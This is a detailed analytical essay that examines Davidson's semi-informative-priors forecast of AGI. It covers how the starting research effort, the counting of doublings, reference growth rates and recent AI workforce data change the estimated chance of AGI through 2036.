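Davidson points out that all three definitions have the drawback of counting new researchers only for the trials they add. People tend to join a field when it is going well, so rapid growth in the number of AI researchers is also evidence that earlier research made good progress.

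## Where to start counting: the problem of the starting effort

Any count of trials needs a start date. Counting doublings also requires a starting amount of research, because there are infinitely many doublings between zero and any positive amount. Going from half a researcher-year to one is a doubling, as is going from a quarter to a half, and so on.

Starting the count at zero effort gives absurd results, because any amount of research then contains infinitely many doublings. If each doubling has the same positive chance of producing AGI, AGI is certain to arrive on the first day of research. If it doesn't arrive, infinitely many trials have failed, and the estimated chance for every later doubling falls to zero. Davidson raises the first problem in a footnote and answers it by allowing for research done before 1956.

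A count of calendar years or single researcher-years can start at zero, and small errors about early work affect it much less than they affect a count of doublings. Suppose historians found another 100 researcher-years of AI work from before 1956. This would add 100 trials to a count of single researcher-years that already exceeds 180,000. But if a count of doublings had started from 100 researcher-years, that starting figure would double, and the count would lose about one of its roughly eleven failed trials.

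### How much the starting effort matters

Davidson's figures for the AI workforce in 1956 and 2019 imply growth of 13% a year and a total of about 183,000 researcher-years. The number of doublings is log2(1 + 183,000/R0), where R0 is the starting effort. The table shows the chance that the next doubling produces AGI, assuming one virtual success and using three different values for the chance that the first doubling produces it.

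| Starting effort (researcher-years) | Doublings by 2019 | Next doubling, if the first had a 50% chance (Laplace) | If the first had a 5% chance | If the first had a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5 | 5.1% | 2.7% | 0.85% |
| 100 | 10.8 | 7.8% | 3.2% | 0.90% |
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 16% | 4.1% | 0.96% |

The choice of starting effort changes the answer by a factor of three under Laplace's rule, by about half with a first-trial probability of 5%, and by only an eighth with 1%. The three columns correspond to 1, 19 and 99 virtual failures, and a few real failures make less difference when there are more virtual ones.

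The starting effort affects the forecast almost entirely through this record of failures. It barely changes how quickly new trials occur, because by 2019 it was a small part of cumulative effort. That year's workforce was adding about 12% a year to the total if R0 was 1 or 100, and 11.6% if R0 was 10,000.

A low first-trial probability gives this protection only if the forecaster sets the chance per doubling on grounds that do not depend on R0. Suppose a forecaster instead began with a 25% chance that AGI would take no more than 183,000 researcher-years. If R0 is 1, that 25% is spread over 17.5 doublings and the next doubling has a 1.4% chance of producing AGI, but if R0 is 10,000, it is spread over only 4.3 doublings and the next has a 5.5% chance. The chance for the next doubling then varies fourfold with R0, which is more than under Laplace's rule. Davidson avoids this by deriving the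 chance per doubling from a yearly chance and the growth rate of a typical research field.

Common sense rules out the smallest values of R0. If R0 is 1, ten researchers complete three and a half doublings in their first year. Even with a 5% chance for the first doubling, a forecaster would have given AGI a 16% chance of arriving within a year of the Dartmouth conference. With R0 at 100, that chance is 0.8%.

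Very large values of R0, the starting effort, are harder to dismiss. If R0 is 10,000, cumulative effort does not double until about 1995, so four decades of AI research count as a single failed trial. For that to be right, the field must have inherited as much useful work in 1956 as it produced in the next 39 years.

### Choosing a value

If there were ten researchers in 1956, Davidson's steady-growth assumption gives a starting effort of about 80 researcher-years at 13% growth, or 90 to 100 at the 11% he uses in his central forecast.

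Under this assumption, cumulative effort grows as fast as the workforce from the first day, so the number of doublings depends only on the growth rate and the time elapsed. At 11% a year, the 64 years to the end of 2020 contain 9.6 doublings whether the field began with ten people or a hundred. A forecaster therefore doesn't need to know how many AI researchers there were in 1956. This is useful because Davidson's figure of ten is only a supposition.

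The amount of earlier research it assumes is also modest. If the field had ten researchers in 1956 and had grown steadily at 13% a year, it would have had one researcher in 1937 and a tenth of one in 1918. All the research before 1956 would then equal about eight years' work by those ten people.

A forecaster could instead estimate the earlier work that AI research drew on. This would include mathematical logic, Alan Turing's theory of computation, the engineering of the first computers, and cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals. There is no agreed way to decide how much of this work should count as AI research. Suppose the estimate is 5,000 researcher-years.

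Including those years can raise or lower the estimated chance of AGI, depending on whether they also count as failed trials. If they count only as starting effort, AI research had completed 5.2 doublings by 2019. If the first doubling had a 5% chance of producing AGI, the next one has a 4.0% chance, compared with 3.2% under the steady-growth assumption. If the forecaster starts counting when the total was one researcher-year, there are 17.5 failed doublings, and the chance falls to 2.7%.

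Davidson defines the start date as a time before which failure to develop AGI is very little evidence about the chance of success afterwards. By that standard, the earlier work should count as starting effort but not as failures. The logic developed around 1900 was useful to AI researchers later, but logicians then had no computer on which to build AGI, so its absence in 1900 is little evidence of how hard it is to develop.

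The same difficulty arises when Davidson counts proportional increases in the computation used to train AI systems. He starts that count from the amount of computation one dollar would buy in 1956. He calls the choice arbitrary, but starting from $10 or $100 raises his forecast for 2036 by only about one or two percentage points. Computation has grown so much since 1956 that most of the failed trials remain even when the starting point is ten or a hundred times higher.

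### Starting in 2000

Some forecasters may think that AGI was out of reach until computers were powerful enough. Davidson takes 2000 as a possible start date for this reason. Around that year, $1 billion could first buy machines capable of 10^15 operations per second, his colleague Joe Carlsmith's median estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain.

When trials are defined by research effort, moving the start date from 1956 to 2000 raises Davidson's central estimate of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 10%, and his high estimate from 15% to 25%. Converting his inputs to doublings explains these increases. The central case assumes 11% growth in research effort and a yearly first-trial probability of 1/300, and the high case assumes 16% and 1/100.

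| Case and start date | Virtual failures | Failed doublings by the end of 2020 | Doublings from 2021 to 2036 | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central, 1956 | 18.2 | 9.6 | 2.4 | 8% |
| Central, 2000 | 18.2 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 10% |
| High, 1956 | 6.0 | 13.7 | 3.4 | 15% |
| High, 2000 | 6.0 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 25% |

The later start removes about two-thirds of the real failures and leaves everything else unchanged. In the central case, the virtual failures outnumber the real ones, so the forecast rises only a little. In the high case, the real failures accounted for most of the pessimism, so removing most of them raises the forecast a lot. The change matters less with calendar-year trials, where the forecast rises from 4.2% to 4.8% at a first-trial probability of 1/300 and from 8.9% to 12% at 1/100.

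These calculations still count research from before 2000 towards the cumulative effort that has to double, and drop only the failures from that period. If a forecaster also reset cumulative effort to a few hundred researcher-years in 2000, the doublings after 2000 would come much faster at first, and their failures would soon replace the ones that the later start was meant to remove.

The case for 2000 also relies on an estimate of how much computation AGI needs, a kind of evidence that Davidson's method otherwise excludes. He gives late start dates much less weight for research effort than for computation. A later start would raise his estimates for research effort, while using half a virtual success instead of one would lower them to about 6% and 9%. He thinks these effects roughly cancel out, so he leaves the estimates at 8% and 15%.

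### Starting centuries earlier

Davidson also considers much earlier starting dates. One is 1945, the date of the first digital computer. Another is about 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols. Someone could even argue for 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work.

If every calendar year counts equally, starting the count in 5000 BC reduces the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2%, almost regardless of the first-trial probability. But a year in ancient Egypt contained far less technological progress than a year in the late twentieth century. Davidson therefore weights each year by world population, by growth in the world economy, or by growth in French income per person. He scales the weights so that the years from 1956 to 2020 average one trial each. The seven thousand years before 1956 then contain between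 139 and 220 trials. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the forecast for 2036 is 4% to 5%, compared with 8.9% if the count starts in 1956.

For research effort, he argues that very early starting dates are less plausible, since there were no AI researchers before 1940, and that they would add few trials anyway. They do add few if relevant research grew slowly. Growth of 1% a year from 1650 to 1956, for example, adds 4.4 failed doublings and lowers his central estimate from 8% to 7%. But they would add many if the forecaster started from a tiny fraction of a researcher-year, because the number of doublings grows without limit as the starting total approaches zero.

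### Distributions without a built-in scale

Another response is to use a rule that depends only on the time or effort spent so far. Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, propose a Pareto distribution, a power law with this property. If a field has failed for time T, the chance that it is still failing at time c × T is c^(−α), whatever T is. At α = 1, a field that has failed for 20 years has a 50% chance of succeeding in the next 20, and one that has failed for 30 years has a 50% chance of succeeding in the next 30.

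They apply it to a milestone that comes before AGI. According to MIRI's *New Paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, they want to predict when AI will start "taxiing to the runway", meaning when people will have a clear idea of how much more progress AGI requires. A forecast made with almost no knowledge of how much progress remains is easier to defend for that milestone than for AGI.

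As trials get shorter, Laplace's rule approaches the Pareto distribution with α = 1. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) reach the same formula in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, where they correct the rule's dependence on the length of a trial. For an event that has not happened in T years, the formula gives a chance of t/(T + t) that it will happen in the next t years. After 64 years without AGI, the chance for the next 16 is 16/80, or 20%, almost exactly what Laplace's rule gives with one-year trials.

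Applying this formula to researcher-years nearly eliminates the problem of the starting effort. After 183,000 researcher-years without AGI, the next 183,000 have a 50% chance of producing it if R0 is zero and a 49% chance if R0 is 10,000. Every doubling of the total is equally likely to produce AGI, and the forecaster doesn't need to count how many doublings have already failed.

The drawback is that α has to determine the chance per doubling. Setting α to 1 makes that chance 50%, about ten times Davidson's figure, and scale invariance gives no reason to prefer one value over another. The formula's results also still depend on the start date when applied to calendar time. Starting the count in 2000 raises the chance of AGI in the 16 years after 2020 from 20% to 44%.

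Davidson objects to how the Pareto distribution treats a field's early years. At α = 1, it gives a field that has failed for one year a 50% chance of succeeding in its second year, the same chance it gives a field that has failed for 30 years of succeeding in the next 30. He thinks the first chance should be far lower, and that the distribution therefore repeats the mistake he finds in Laplace's rule.

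He accepts scale invariance once a project has taken much longer than anyone expected, since past failure is then the main reason for doubt. His own distributions all approach a Pareto distribution at that stage. AI has not reached it if the first-trial probability was 1/300 per year, because after 64 years of failure his formula gives a 15% chance of AGI in the next 64, while scale invariance would give 50%. If each doubling is a trial, AI cannot in practice reach that stage, because the failed doublings would have to far outnumber the 18 virtual failures in his central case. The first-trial probability and the starting effort therefore both still matter.

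### One choice instead of two

Since only the sum of virtual and real failures matters in Davidson's model, a forecaster can exchange an earlier start date for a lower first-trial probability. In his example, someone who starts in 5000 BC at 1/100 and counts 139 weighted trials before 1956 has the same beliefs in 1956 as someone who starts in that year at 1/239. For v virtual successes, the general rule is

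1/ftp in 1956 = 1/ftp at the earlier date + (failures before 1956)/v

In a footnote, Davidson multiplies the number of failures by v instead of dividing by it. This conflicts with his own updating formula but makes no difference when v is 1.

The same exchange explains the effect of starting in 2000. In the central case, a forecaster who began in 1956 with 18.2 virtual failures had seen 6.6 doublings fail by 2000. A forecaster who starts in 2000 and counts those doublings as virtual failures, for a total of 24.8, gets the same 8% for 2036 as the one who began in 1956. Starting in 2000 gives 10% only if the forecaster applies the original first-trial probability 44 years later. This is reasonable if AGI was impossible before 2000, but not if the earlier failures were informative.

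When the trials are doublings, a lower starting effort (R0) can likewise substitute for virtual failures. Once the research done since the start is much larger than R0, halving R0 adds one failed doubling, which has the same effect as adding one virtual failure. A forecaster with an R0 of 1 and 19 virtual failures now makes the same predictions as one with an R0 of 100 and 25.6 virtual failures. In 1956, however, the first would have given AGI a 16% chance within a year and the second 0.6%.

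For forecasts made today, then, R0 is no more arbitrary than the first-trial probability, and its plausible range is narrower. Davidson's preferred yearly probabilities range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. When trials are doublings, these correspond to 61 and 6 virtual failures, a difference of 55. Changing R0 from 1 to 10,000 removes only 13 failed doublings.

A forecaster still has to choose the starting point and the first-trial probability consistently. Davidson bases his first-trial probability partly on how long other scientific fields took to reach their goals, and those durations depend on when he takes each field to have begun. A forecaster who traces AI back to seventeenth-century philosophy should trace the other fields back to their distant origins too. This would lengthen their completion times and so lower the first-trial probability for AI.

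## When doublings of effort keep pace with the calendar

If the number of researchers in a field grows by the same percentage every year, the field's cumulative effort eventually grows by that percentage too. Cumulative effort then doubles at equal intervals, so counting doublings is the same as measuring time in a unit longer than a year.

In the simplest case, suppose the number of AI researchers had always risen by 11% a year. The list of yearly headcounts up to 2021 would then be the list up to 2020 with every entry 11% higher, so its sum, which is cumulative effort, would also be 11% higher.

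A field with a definite beginning gets there more gradually. At any moment,

growth rate of R = L/R

because L is the number of researcher-years that the field adds per year. If L grows faster than R, this ratio rises and cumulative effort speeds up. If L grows more slowly, the ratio falls. Either way, the growth rate of R moves towards that of L. Suppose AI had ten researchers in 1956 and a starting effort of 1,000 researcher-years, about ten times what steady growth would imply. With the workforce growing by 11% a year, cumulative effort would have grown by only about 1% in the first year. Its growth rate would have reached half the workforce's by about 1978 and 99% of it by 2020.

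The table shows how often cumulative effort doubles once the two rates match.

| Yearly growth | Years per doubling | Doublings in the 64 years to the end of 2020 | Doublings from 2021 to 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | 16.5 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| 11% | 6.6 | 9.6 | 2.4 |
| 21% | 3.6 | 17.6 | 4.4 |

Counting doublings instead of calendar years doesn't change the forecast, as long as the forecaster converts the virtual failures at the same rate. A first-trial probability of 1/300 per year means 299 virtual failures. At 11% growth, these equal 45 doublings, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 2.4/(45 + 9.6 + 2.4), or 4.2%, the same as when counting calendar years.

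Researchers who study manufacturing costs have found the same equivalence. For many products, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles, a pattern known as an experience curve. A rival rule assumes that cost falls by a constant percentage each year. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) shows that the two rules are indistinguishable if cumulative production grows at a constant rate. On data for 51 products and technologies, the two rules gave about equally accurate forecasts because cumulative production had mostly followed a smooth exponential trend.

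Lafond and colleagues also cite work by Christopher Magee and others on technologies in which experience, measured by patents per year, did not grow exponentially. Costs still fell exponentially. This is some evidence that time matters more than effort, although patents are a rough measure of experience. For AI, a long period of research growth at a steady rate would give no evidence about which matters more. Counting doublings changes a forecast only if AI's growth rate changes or the forecaster compares AI with fields that grow at other rates.

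### From a chance per year to a chance per doubling

Davidson compares the growth of AI research effort with typical growth in other fields, and this comparison accounts for the whole rise in his 2036 forecast from 4.2% to 8%. His figure of 1/300 per year reflects how long other research fields took to reach their goals. He assumes that effort in such fields typically grows at a reference rate, for which he mainly uses 4.3% a year. He then sets the chance per doubling so that counting doublings gives the same forecast as counting calendar years for a field growing at that rate. If AI research grows faster, it completes more trials per year and its chance of success is higher.

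In his central case, a doubling takes 16.5 years at 4.3% annual growth, so 299 virtual failures measured in years become 18.2 measured in doublings. The first doubling then has a 1/19.2 chance of producing AGI, or 5.2%, slightly below the 6% in Davidson's notes.

AI research, growing at 11%, makes as much proportional progress in one year as a typical field makes in

log(1.11) / log(1.043) = 2.48 years

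The 64 years to the end of 2020 are therefore worth about 159 typical years, and the 16 years to the end of 2036 are worth about 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 is

40 / (299 + 159 + 40) = 8%

Counting in doublings gives the same result, 2.4/(18.2 + 9.6 + 2.4). By the end of 2020, 9.6 doublings had passed without producing AGI, which lowered the estimated chance that the next doubling would produce it from 5.2% to 3.5%.

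AI completes trials 2.48 times as fast as a typical field, but the forecast rises only 1.9-fold because faster growth also means more failures before 2020. At any constant growth rate, the years from 2021 to 2036 contain a quarter as many trials as the 64 years before them. So even if growth were fast enough to make the virtual failures irrelevant, the chance of AGI by 2036 would be at most 20%, the figure from Laplace's rule. The forecast could be higher only if growth sped up after 2020 or some of the earlier failures didn't count.

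A forecaster unsure whether to count years or doublings could start in 1956 with equal weight on each. Davidson finds that the absence of AGI by 2020 lowers the weight on doublings from 50% to 44%, and the combined forecast for 2036 is 5.9%. In another variation, he counts only doublings but starts with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible. The failures up to 2020 raise that chance to 28%, and the forecast for 2036 falls from 7.9% to 5.7%.

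### How the two growth rates affect the forecast

Davidson repeats the calculation with a reference growth rate of 8.6%, the high end of the rates for individual fields in his data. A doubling in a typical field then takes 8.4 years, and the initial chance per doubling falls from 5.2% to 2.7%. The table gives his results for the chance of AGI by 2036. (In the current online edition, the appendix table for 8.6% carries the heading 4.3%, but its central figure of 5.1% is the one that the main text gives for 8.6%.)

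| First-trial probability per year | Calendar-year forecast | Reference growth | AI grows 3% | 7% | 11% | 16% | 21% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 4.3% | 7.3% | 11% | 13% | 15% | 16% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 8.6% | 4.5% | 8.0% | 10% | 12% | 13% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 4.3% | 3.2% | 6.0% | 7.9% | 9.7% | 11% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 8.6% | 1.8% | 3.6% | 5.1% | 6.5% | 7.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 4.3% | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% | 4.4% | 5.3% |
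| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 0.55% | 1.2% | 1.8% | 2.5% | 3.1% |

Counting doublings of research effort gives a lower forecast than counting calendar years if AI research grows more slowly than the reference field. Davidson's overall range for this trial definition is 2% to 15%. The low end combines a first-trial probability of 1/1,000 with 7% growth in AI research, and the high end combines 1/100 with 16% growth. Both assume the reference field grows at 4.3%. The first-trial probability still affects the forecast most. At 11% growth, raising it from 1/1,000 to 1/100 multiplies the forecast by about four, while doubling the reference rate cuts the central forecast by about a third.

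The range for AI is wide, from 3% to 21%, because the field had been poorly measured. Davidson found no direct count of AI researchers over time, so he used substitutes. His preferred source, the AI Index 2019, shows peer-reviewed AI papers rising from 10,319 to 88,429 in twenty years, or 11.4% a year. Attendance at the largest AI conferences grew by 21% a year between 2011 and 2018. But data from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, show AI publications growing by only 3% a year over roughly the same decade, after much faster growth earlier. The Chinese technology company Tencent estimated that there were 200,000 people in the field worldwide, which implies growth of 17% a year if there were ten researchers in 1956.

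He also applies a single growth rate to the whole period from 1956, although the counts of papers cover only its last two decades. Steady growth of 11% from ten people would have produced about 7,000 researchers by 2019, not the 22,400 who published that year. To reach 22,400, the field must have begun with about 31 people or grown faster than 11% at some stage.

### Is 4.3% a fair reference?

The reference rate describes the whole US research effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the 2017 working-paper version of their study of chips and crops, Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimate that US research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and 2000–2014, or 4.3% a year. They measure effort by spending adjusted for wages, rather than by headcount, and include spending on some software, music, books and films as well as research and development.

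Davidson therefore compares AI's growth in papers with the country's growth in wage-adjusted spending. The AI Index data allow a comparison in the same unit. AI's share of all peer-reviewed papers roughly tripled while the number of AI papers rose 8.6-fold, so the number of papers across all fields must have grown about 2.9-fold in twenty years, or 5.4% a year. Using that as the reference rate gives a central forecast of about 7% instead of 8%, so the choice of unit alone makes little difference.

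Individual fields vary much more. Bloom and colleagues found that research effort grew by about 7% a year for chips and by up to 8% for crops. Across 15,000 US companies, the number of researchers grew by only 2% to 5% a year, according to a summary by the University of Chicago Booth School of Business.

An economy-wide average also gives large fields more weight than small ones. As Davidson points out, total research could grow by 4.3% if a few big fields grew by 1% and many small ones by 8%. The typical field would then grow almost twice as fast as the total. He accepts that this is a reason to use a higher reference rate.

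The case for a higher rate is even stronger for young fields, because a field that starts with a handful of people must grow quickly for decades to become large. A field that began with ten researchers in 1956 would have had only about 150 by 2020 if it grew by 4.3% a year, but about 2,000 if it grew by 8.6%. Few people would call a field of 150 researchers a major scientific field, yet Davidson's reference class for AGI consists of goals that serious fields pursued.

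As Davidson says, the right reference would be the average growth of the research efforts behind his figure of 1/300, but he doesn't estimate it. If those efforts also grew by 11% a year in their early decades, AI is typical and the forecast returns to 4.2%. His alternative reference of 8.6% growth gives a forecast of 5.1%, and it seems at least as reasonable for a field of AI's age as 4.3%. The rise in the forecast from 4% to 8% therefore depends more on a loose comparison between a new field and an entire country's research than on the economics of research.

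The conversion also assumes that a doubling of effort takes AI as far towards its goal as it takes a typical field towards its own. Differences between fields in the returns to research could make this false. The estimates of r range from about 0.2 for some crops to 5 for chips, but they use such different measures of technology that they can't show whether AI gets more or less progress towards its goal from a doubling than a typical field does.

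### When hiring speeds up

The calculations so far have assumed constant growth. When the workforce starts growing faster, the growth rate of cumulative effort rises only slowly, because most of that effort is work already done.

In a footnote, Davidson compares two histories. In one, the number of AI researchers grows by 16% a year from 1956 to 2036. In the other, it grows by 11% a year until 2020 and by 16% after that. The two fields grow equally fast after 2020, but the second has more past research relative to its current size, so each new year of work raises its total by a smaller percentage. In the second history, cumulative effort is still growing by 11% a year when hiring speeds up. That rate reaches 13% after five years, 14.5% after ten and 15.4% after sixteen. By the end of 2036, the workforce has doubled 3.4 times since the speed-up, but cumulative effort has doubled only 3.0 times.

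The slower start leaves fewer failed trials before 2020, which raises the chance of AGI by 2036, but also fewer trials between 2020 and 2036, which lowers it. With the 4.3% reference rate and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the effects nearly cancel and both histories give 9.7%. At 1/100 the past failures matter more, so the second history gives 16% and the first 15%. Davidson concludes that a forecaster who expects faster growth can apply the new rate to the whole period without much error.

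Applying the new growth rate only to the future is a worse shortcut. A forecaster might count 9.6 doublings before 2020, based on 11% growth, and 3.4 afterwards, based on steady 16% growth. This would give a probability of AGI of 11% instead of 9.7%.

The same delay keeps cumulative effort growing quickly after hiring slows. In his long-range forecasts, Davidson assumes that the workforce grows 11% a year until 2036 and 4.3% a year after that. Between 2036 and 2100, the workforce would double 3.9 times and cumulative effort 5.1 times. A forecaster who counted one doubling every 16.5 years from 2036 would miss more than a fifth of the trials in that period.

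### When the workforce stops growing

With a constant number of researchers, each year adds the same amount to a growing total, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. After steady growth of 13% a year, cumulative effort equals about eight years of work by the current number of researchers. If growth then stops, the next three doublings take about 8, 16 and 33 years, whereas each doubling took less than six years during the growth. The first ten doublings after growth stops would take over 8,000 years in total.

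If the AI workforce had grown steadily by 11% a year until the end of 2020 and then stopped growing, cumulative research effort would have doubled 1.4 times in the following 16 years instead of 2.4 times. Davidson's central forecast for 2036 would have been 4.9% instead of 8%. That is still slightly above the calendar-year figure, because the large workforce of 2020 would have kept adding to a fairly small total of past effort.

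If the research workforce stops growing, calendar-year trials continue at the same pace, but doublings eventually become very rare. The table gives Davidson's results, using his central inputs, for a workforce that stops growing in 2100, which he treats as year 150 of the effort. He warns that his approximation could be off by a few percentage points. The last column applies the usual formula to calendar years.

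| Years of effort | No AGI, 4.3% growth until 2100 | No AGI, 12.9% growth until 2100 | No AGI, calendar-year trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 67% | 40% | 67% |
| 300 | 60% | 35% | 50% |
| 600 | 58% | 34% | 33% |
| 1,200 | 56% | 34% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 51% | 32% | 3% |
| 1.2 million | 41% | 28% | 0.02% |

If annual research effort grows 12.9% a year for 150 years and then plateaus, cumulative effort doubles about 26 times in those 150 years and only about 17 times in the next 1.2 million. Most of the probability that AGI ever arrives therefore falls before the plateau. A forecaster who counts doublings this way has to accept that if AGI doesn't arrive while the field is growing, it probably won't arrive for an extremely long time.

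If all AI researchers are human, their number must eventually level off, because exponential growth would require more researchers than there are people. If the number grew 11% a year from 22,400 in 2019, it would pass ten billion in about 125 years. At 21% a year, it would do so in less than 70. Davidson accepts this point and expects the number to level off by 2100, by which time the United Nations forecasts that the world's population will have stopped growing.

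The limit could take effect well before then. At 12.9% annual growth, there would be about 360 million AI researchers in 2100, or 5% of the world's population when Davidson wrote. He considers this unlikely but not completely impossible. If growth slows earlier, fewer doublings will occur, and the chance of no AGI will be higher than the 12.9% column shows. The limit barely affects the forecast for 2036, because 11% annual growth would produce only about 130,000 researchers by then.

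## What workforce growth implies for the 2030s

Davidson's forecast used data that ended in about 2019. Updating it requires estimating how fast the number of AI researchers has grown since then and how long that growth can last. No standard yearly count of AI researchers worldwide exists, so forecasters still have to rely on substitutes, which now differ even more than they did in 2021.

### Growth since 2019

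The broadest substitute is the number of publications. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts about 102,000 English-language AI publications in computer science for 2013 and 258,000 for 2024, an average growth of 8.8% a year, with only 6.3% in the final year. These figures don't continue the series that Davidson preferred, because the AI Index has since changed databases. Its new count for 2013 is already higher than the 88,429 papers at the end of the old series.

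The number of papers at the leading conferences has grown about three times as fast. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counts 1,206 papers at five of them in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, a rise of 26% a year. One of the five did not meet in 2014, which slightly exaggerates the growth. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) finds a rise at a slightly different set of five, from about 2,445 papers in 2017 to 19,800 in 2025, or 30% a year.

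But these conferences are a small and changing part of the field. According to Stanford HAI, conference papers fell from 36.6% of AI publications in 2013 to 23.8% in 2024, so their total number grew by less than 5% a year. Some of the growth at the leading conferences must therefore have come from researchers who would once have published elsewhere and from organisers accepting more papers.

The number of AI preprints, papers posted online before peer review, has also risen quickly. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) sorts them by the authors' employers. University preprints rose by about 44% in 2024 and 33% in 2025, while company preprints rose by 105% and then 20%.

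| Measure | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| All AI publications in computer science | 2013–2024 | 8.8% |
| All AI publications in computer science | 2023–2024 | 6.3% |
| Papers at five leading conferences | 2014–2024 | 26% |
| Papers at a slightly different five | 2017–2025 | 30% |
| University preprints | 2024–2025 | 33% |
| Company preprints | 2024–2025 | 20% |
| AI patents granted worldwide | 2010–2024 | 29% |
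| AI patents granted worldwide | 2023–2024 | 8.2% |

In 2021, Davidson's sources gave workforce growth rates from 3% to 21% a year, and he settled on 11%. The broadest newer measure is a little below 11%, and several narrower ones are above 21%. His 11% still looks reasonable for the field as a whole. A figure of 30% is defensible only for someone who thinks the leading conferences represent the research that matters for AGI.

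All these measures count output, so they track the workforce only if output per person stays the same. If the average researcher published 5% more each year, perhaps with help from AI writing tools, 8.8% growth in publications would mean only 3.6% growth in researchers.

Direct counts of people are hard to compare over time. Stanford HAI reports 101,120 attendances at 16 conferences in 2025. This figure counts people once for each conference they attended, and it includes online attendance, which organisers find difficult to measure. The same report lists 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. The total for the 21 countries listed is about 523,000, but this excludes China.

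That is a large omission. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) attributes about 36% of AI publications in 2025 to China and 12% to the United States. If China's share of researchers matched its share of publications, there would be at least 800,000 researchers worldwide.

Davidson's figure of 22,400 for 2019 is based on a much stricter definition. Growth of 11% a year would have raised it to about 46,000 by 2026, and growth of 30% to about 140,000. Strict and loose definitions give the same number of doublings if both counts grow at the same rate.

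### Why a few companies are not the field

Staff numbers at leading AI companies have recently at least doubled each year, far faster than the whole field has grown by any measure. Suppose these companies employ 5,000 of the world's 500,000 AI researchers. Doubling their staff would enlarge the field by 1% if every recruit were new to AI, and not at all if every recruit came from a university or another AI company. They also could not keep doubling for long, because after seven years they would need 640,000 people, more than the whole field has now.

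Publication counts probably miss some of this growth. According to Stanford HAI, companies contributed to 19 of the 100 most-cited AI publications from 2022 but only six of the 100 from 2024, even though their share of notable new models kept rising. If companies now publish less of what they discover, a researcher who leaves a university for a company may stop appearing in the counts while doing the same work.

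The 4.3% reference rate describes the entire US research effort, so it is unsuitable if a forecaster counts only these companies' staff because they think no one else is anywhere near AGI. The fair comparison would be with the leading few organisations in other young fields, whose staff probably grew quickly too.

### How long growth can last

At 30% growth a year, the 2025 workforce of 523,000 authors and inventors would grow nearly 14-fold to about 7 million by 2035, and the field would need another 2 million recruits in 2036. At 11% a year, the workforce would reach 1.5 million by 2035, and the field would need about 160,000 recruits the following year.

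Some recruits can come from the rest of computer science. AI already accounts for 40.9% of computer science publications in the AI Index data. If its share of researchers is similar, the AI field would grow about 2.4-fold if every other computer scientist switched to AI. That would sustain 30% annual growth for less than four years, or 11% for less than nine. After that, recruits would have to come from other disciplines or from newly trained students.

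Training researchers is slow because a doctorate typically takes around five years. Higher pay can't shorten that, but it can attract physicists, statisticians and software engineers more quickly. When companies use pay to compete for the same experienced people, they raise salaries without increasing the number of researchers.

Enrolment in US computing programmes has started to fall, according to National Student Clearinghouse data from October 2026. Smaller intakes would reduce the number of new researchers only some years later, and the effect may be modest because most computing students never become AI researchers.

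The number of AI scholars moving to the United States has also fallen, by 89% since 2017 according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). This seriously constrains American laboratories but limits the worldwide research effort less, because people who stay in other countries can do AI research there.

The size of the human population ultimately limits the number of AI researchers. That limit seems distant at 12.9% annual growth, which Davidson calculates would produce 360 million AI researchers by 2100. But at 30% a year, a field of 523,000 people in 2025 would pass 360 million in about 2050 and ten billion in the early 2060s. Growth of 30% a year could continue for several more years, but it would be surprising if it lasted through the 2030s.

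### The chance of AGI from 2027 to 2036

The calculations below use Davidson's central inputs, count only human researchers and assume that 2026 ends without AGI. His starting belief is equivalent to having seen 18.2 doublings of cumulative effort pass without AGI (18.2 "virtual failures").

If the number of researchers has grown by 11% a year since 1956 and continues to do so, cumulative effort completes 0.151 doublings a year. The 70 years to the end of 2026 then contain 10.5 failed doublings, and the next ten years contain 1.5. The chance of AGI in those ten years is

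1.5 / (18.2 + 10.5 + 1.5) = 5.0%

If cumulative effort instead grows by 30% a year from 2027, the next ten years contain 3.8 doublings, and the chance is

3.8 / (18.2 + 10.5 + 3.8) = 12%

This second figure is too high for a field that has only just started to grow faster, because cumulative effort at first grows more slowly than the workforce. If the number of researchers begins growing by 30% a year in 2027, the next ten years of work will equal 5.1 times all the work done before. The total will then be 6.1 times as large, or 2.6 doublings, which gives an 8.3% chance of AGI.

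The conference data suggest that workforce growth instead rose to 30% a year at the start of 2017. In that case, cumulative effort would have doubled 11.6 times by the end of 2026 and would be growing by about 27% a year. If the workforce kept growing by 30% a year, cumulative effort would double another 3.6 times over the following ten years, and the chance of AGI in that period would be 11%.

| Growth in the number of researchers | Failed doublings by the end of 2026 | Doublings from 2027 to 2036 | AGI from 2027 to 2036 |
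|---|---|---|---|
| 11% until 2026, then none | 10.5 | 1.0 | 3.5% |
| 11% until 2026, then 6.3% | 10.5 | 1.3 | 4.3% |
| 11% throughout | 10.5 | 1.5 | 5.0% |
| 11% until 2026, then 30% | 10.5 | 2.6 | 8.3% |
| 11% until 2016, 30% until 2030, then none | 11.6 | 2.7 | 8.4% |
| 11% until 2016, then 30% | 11.6 | 3.6 | 11% |

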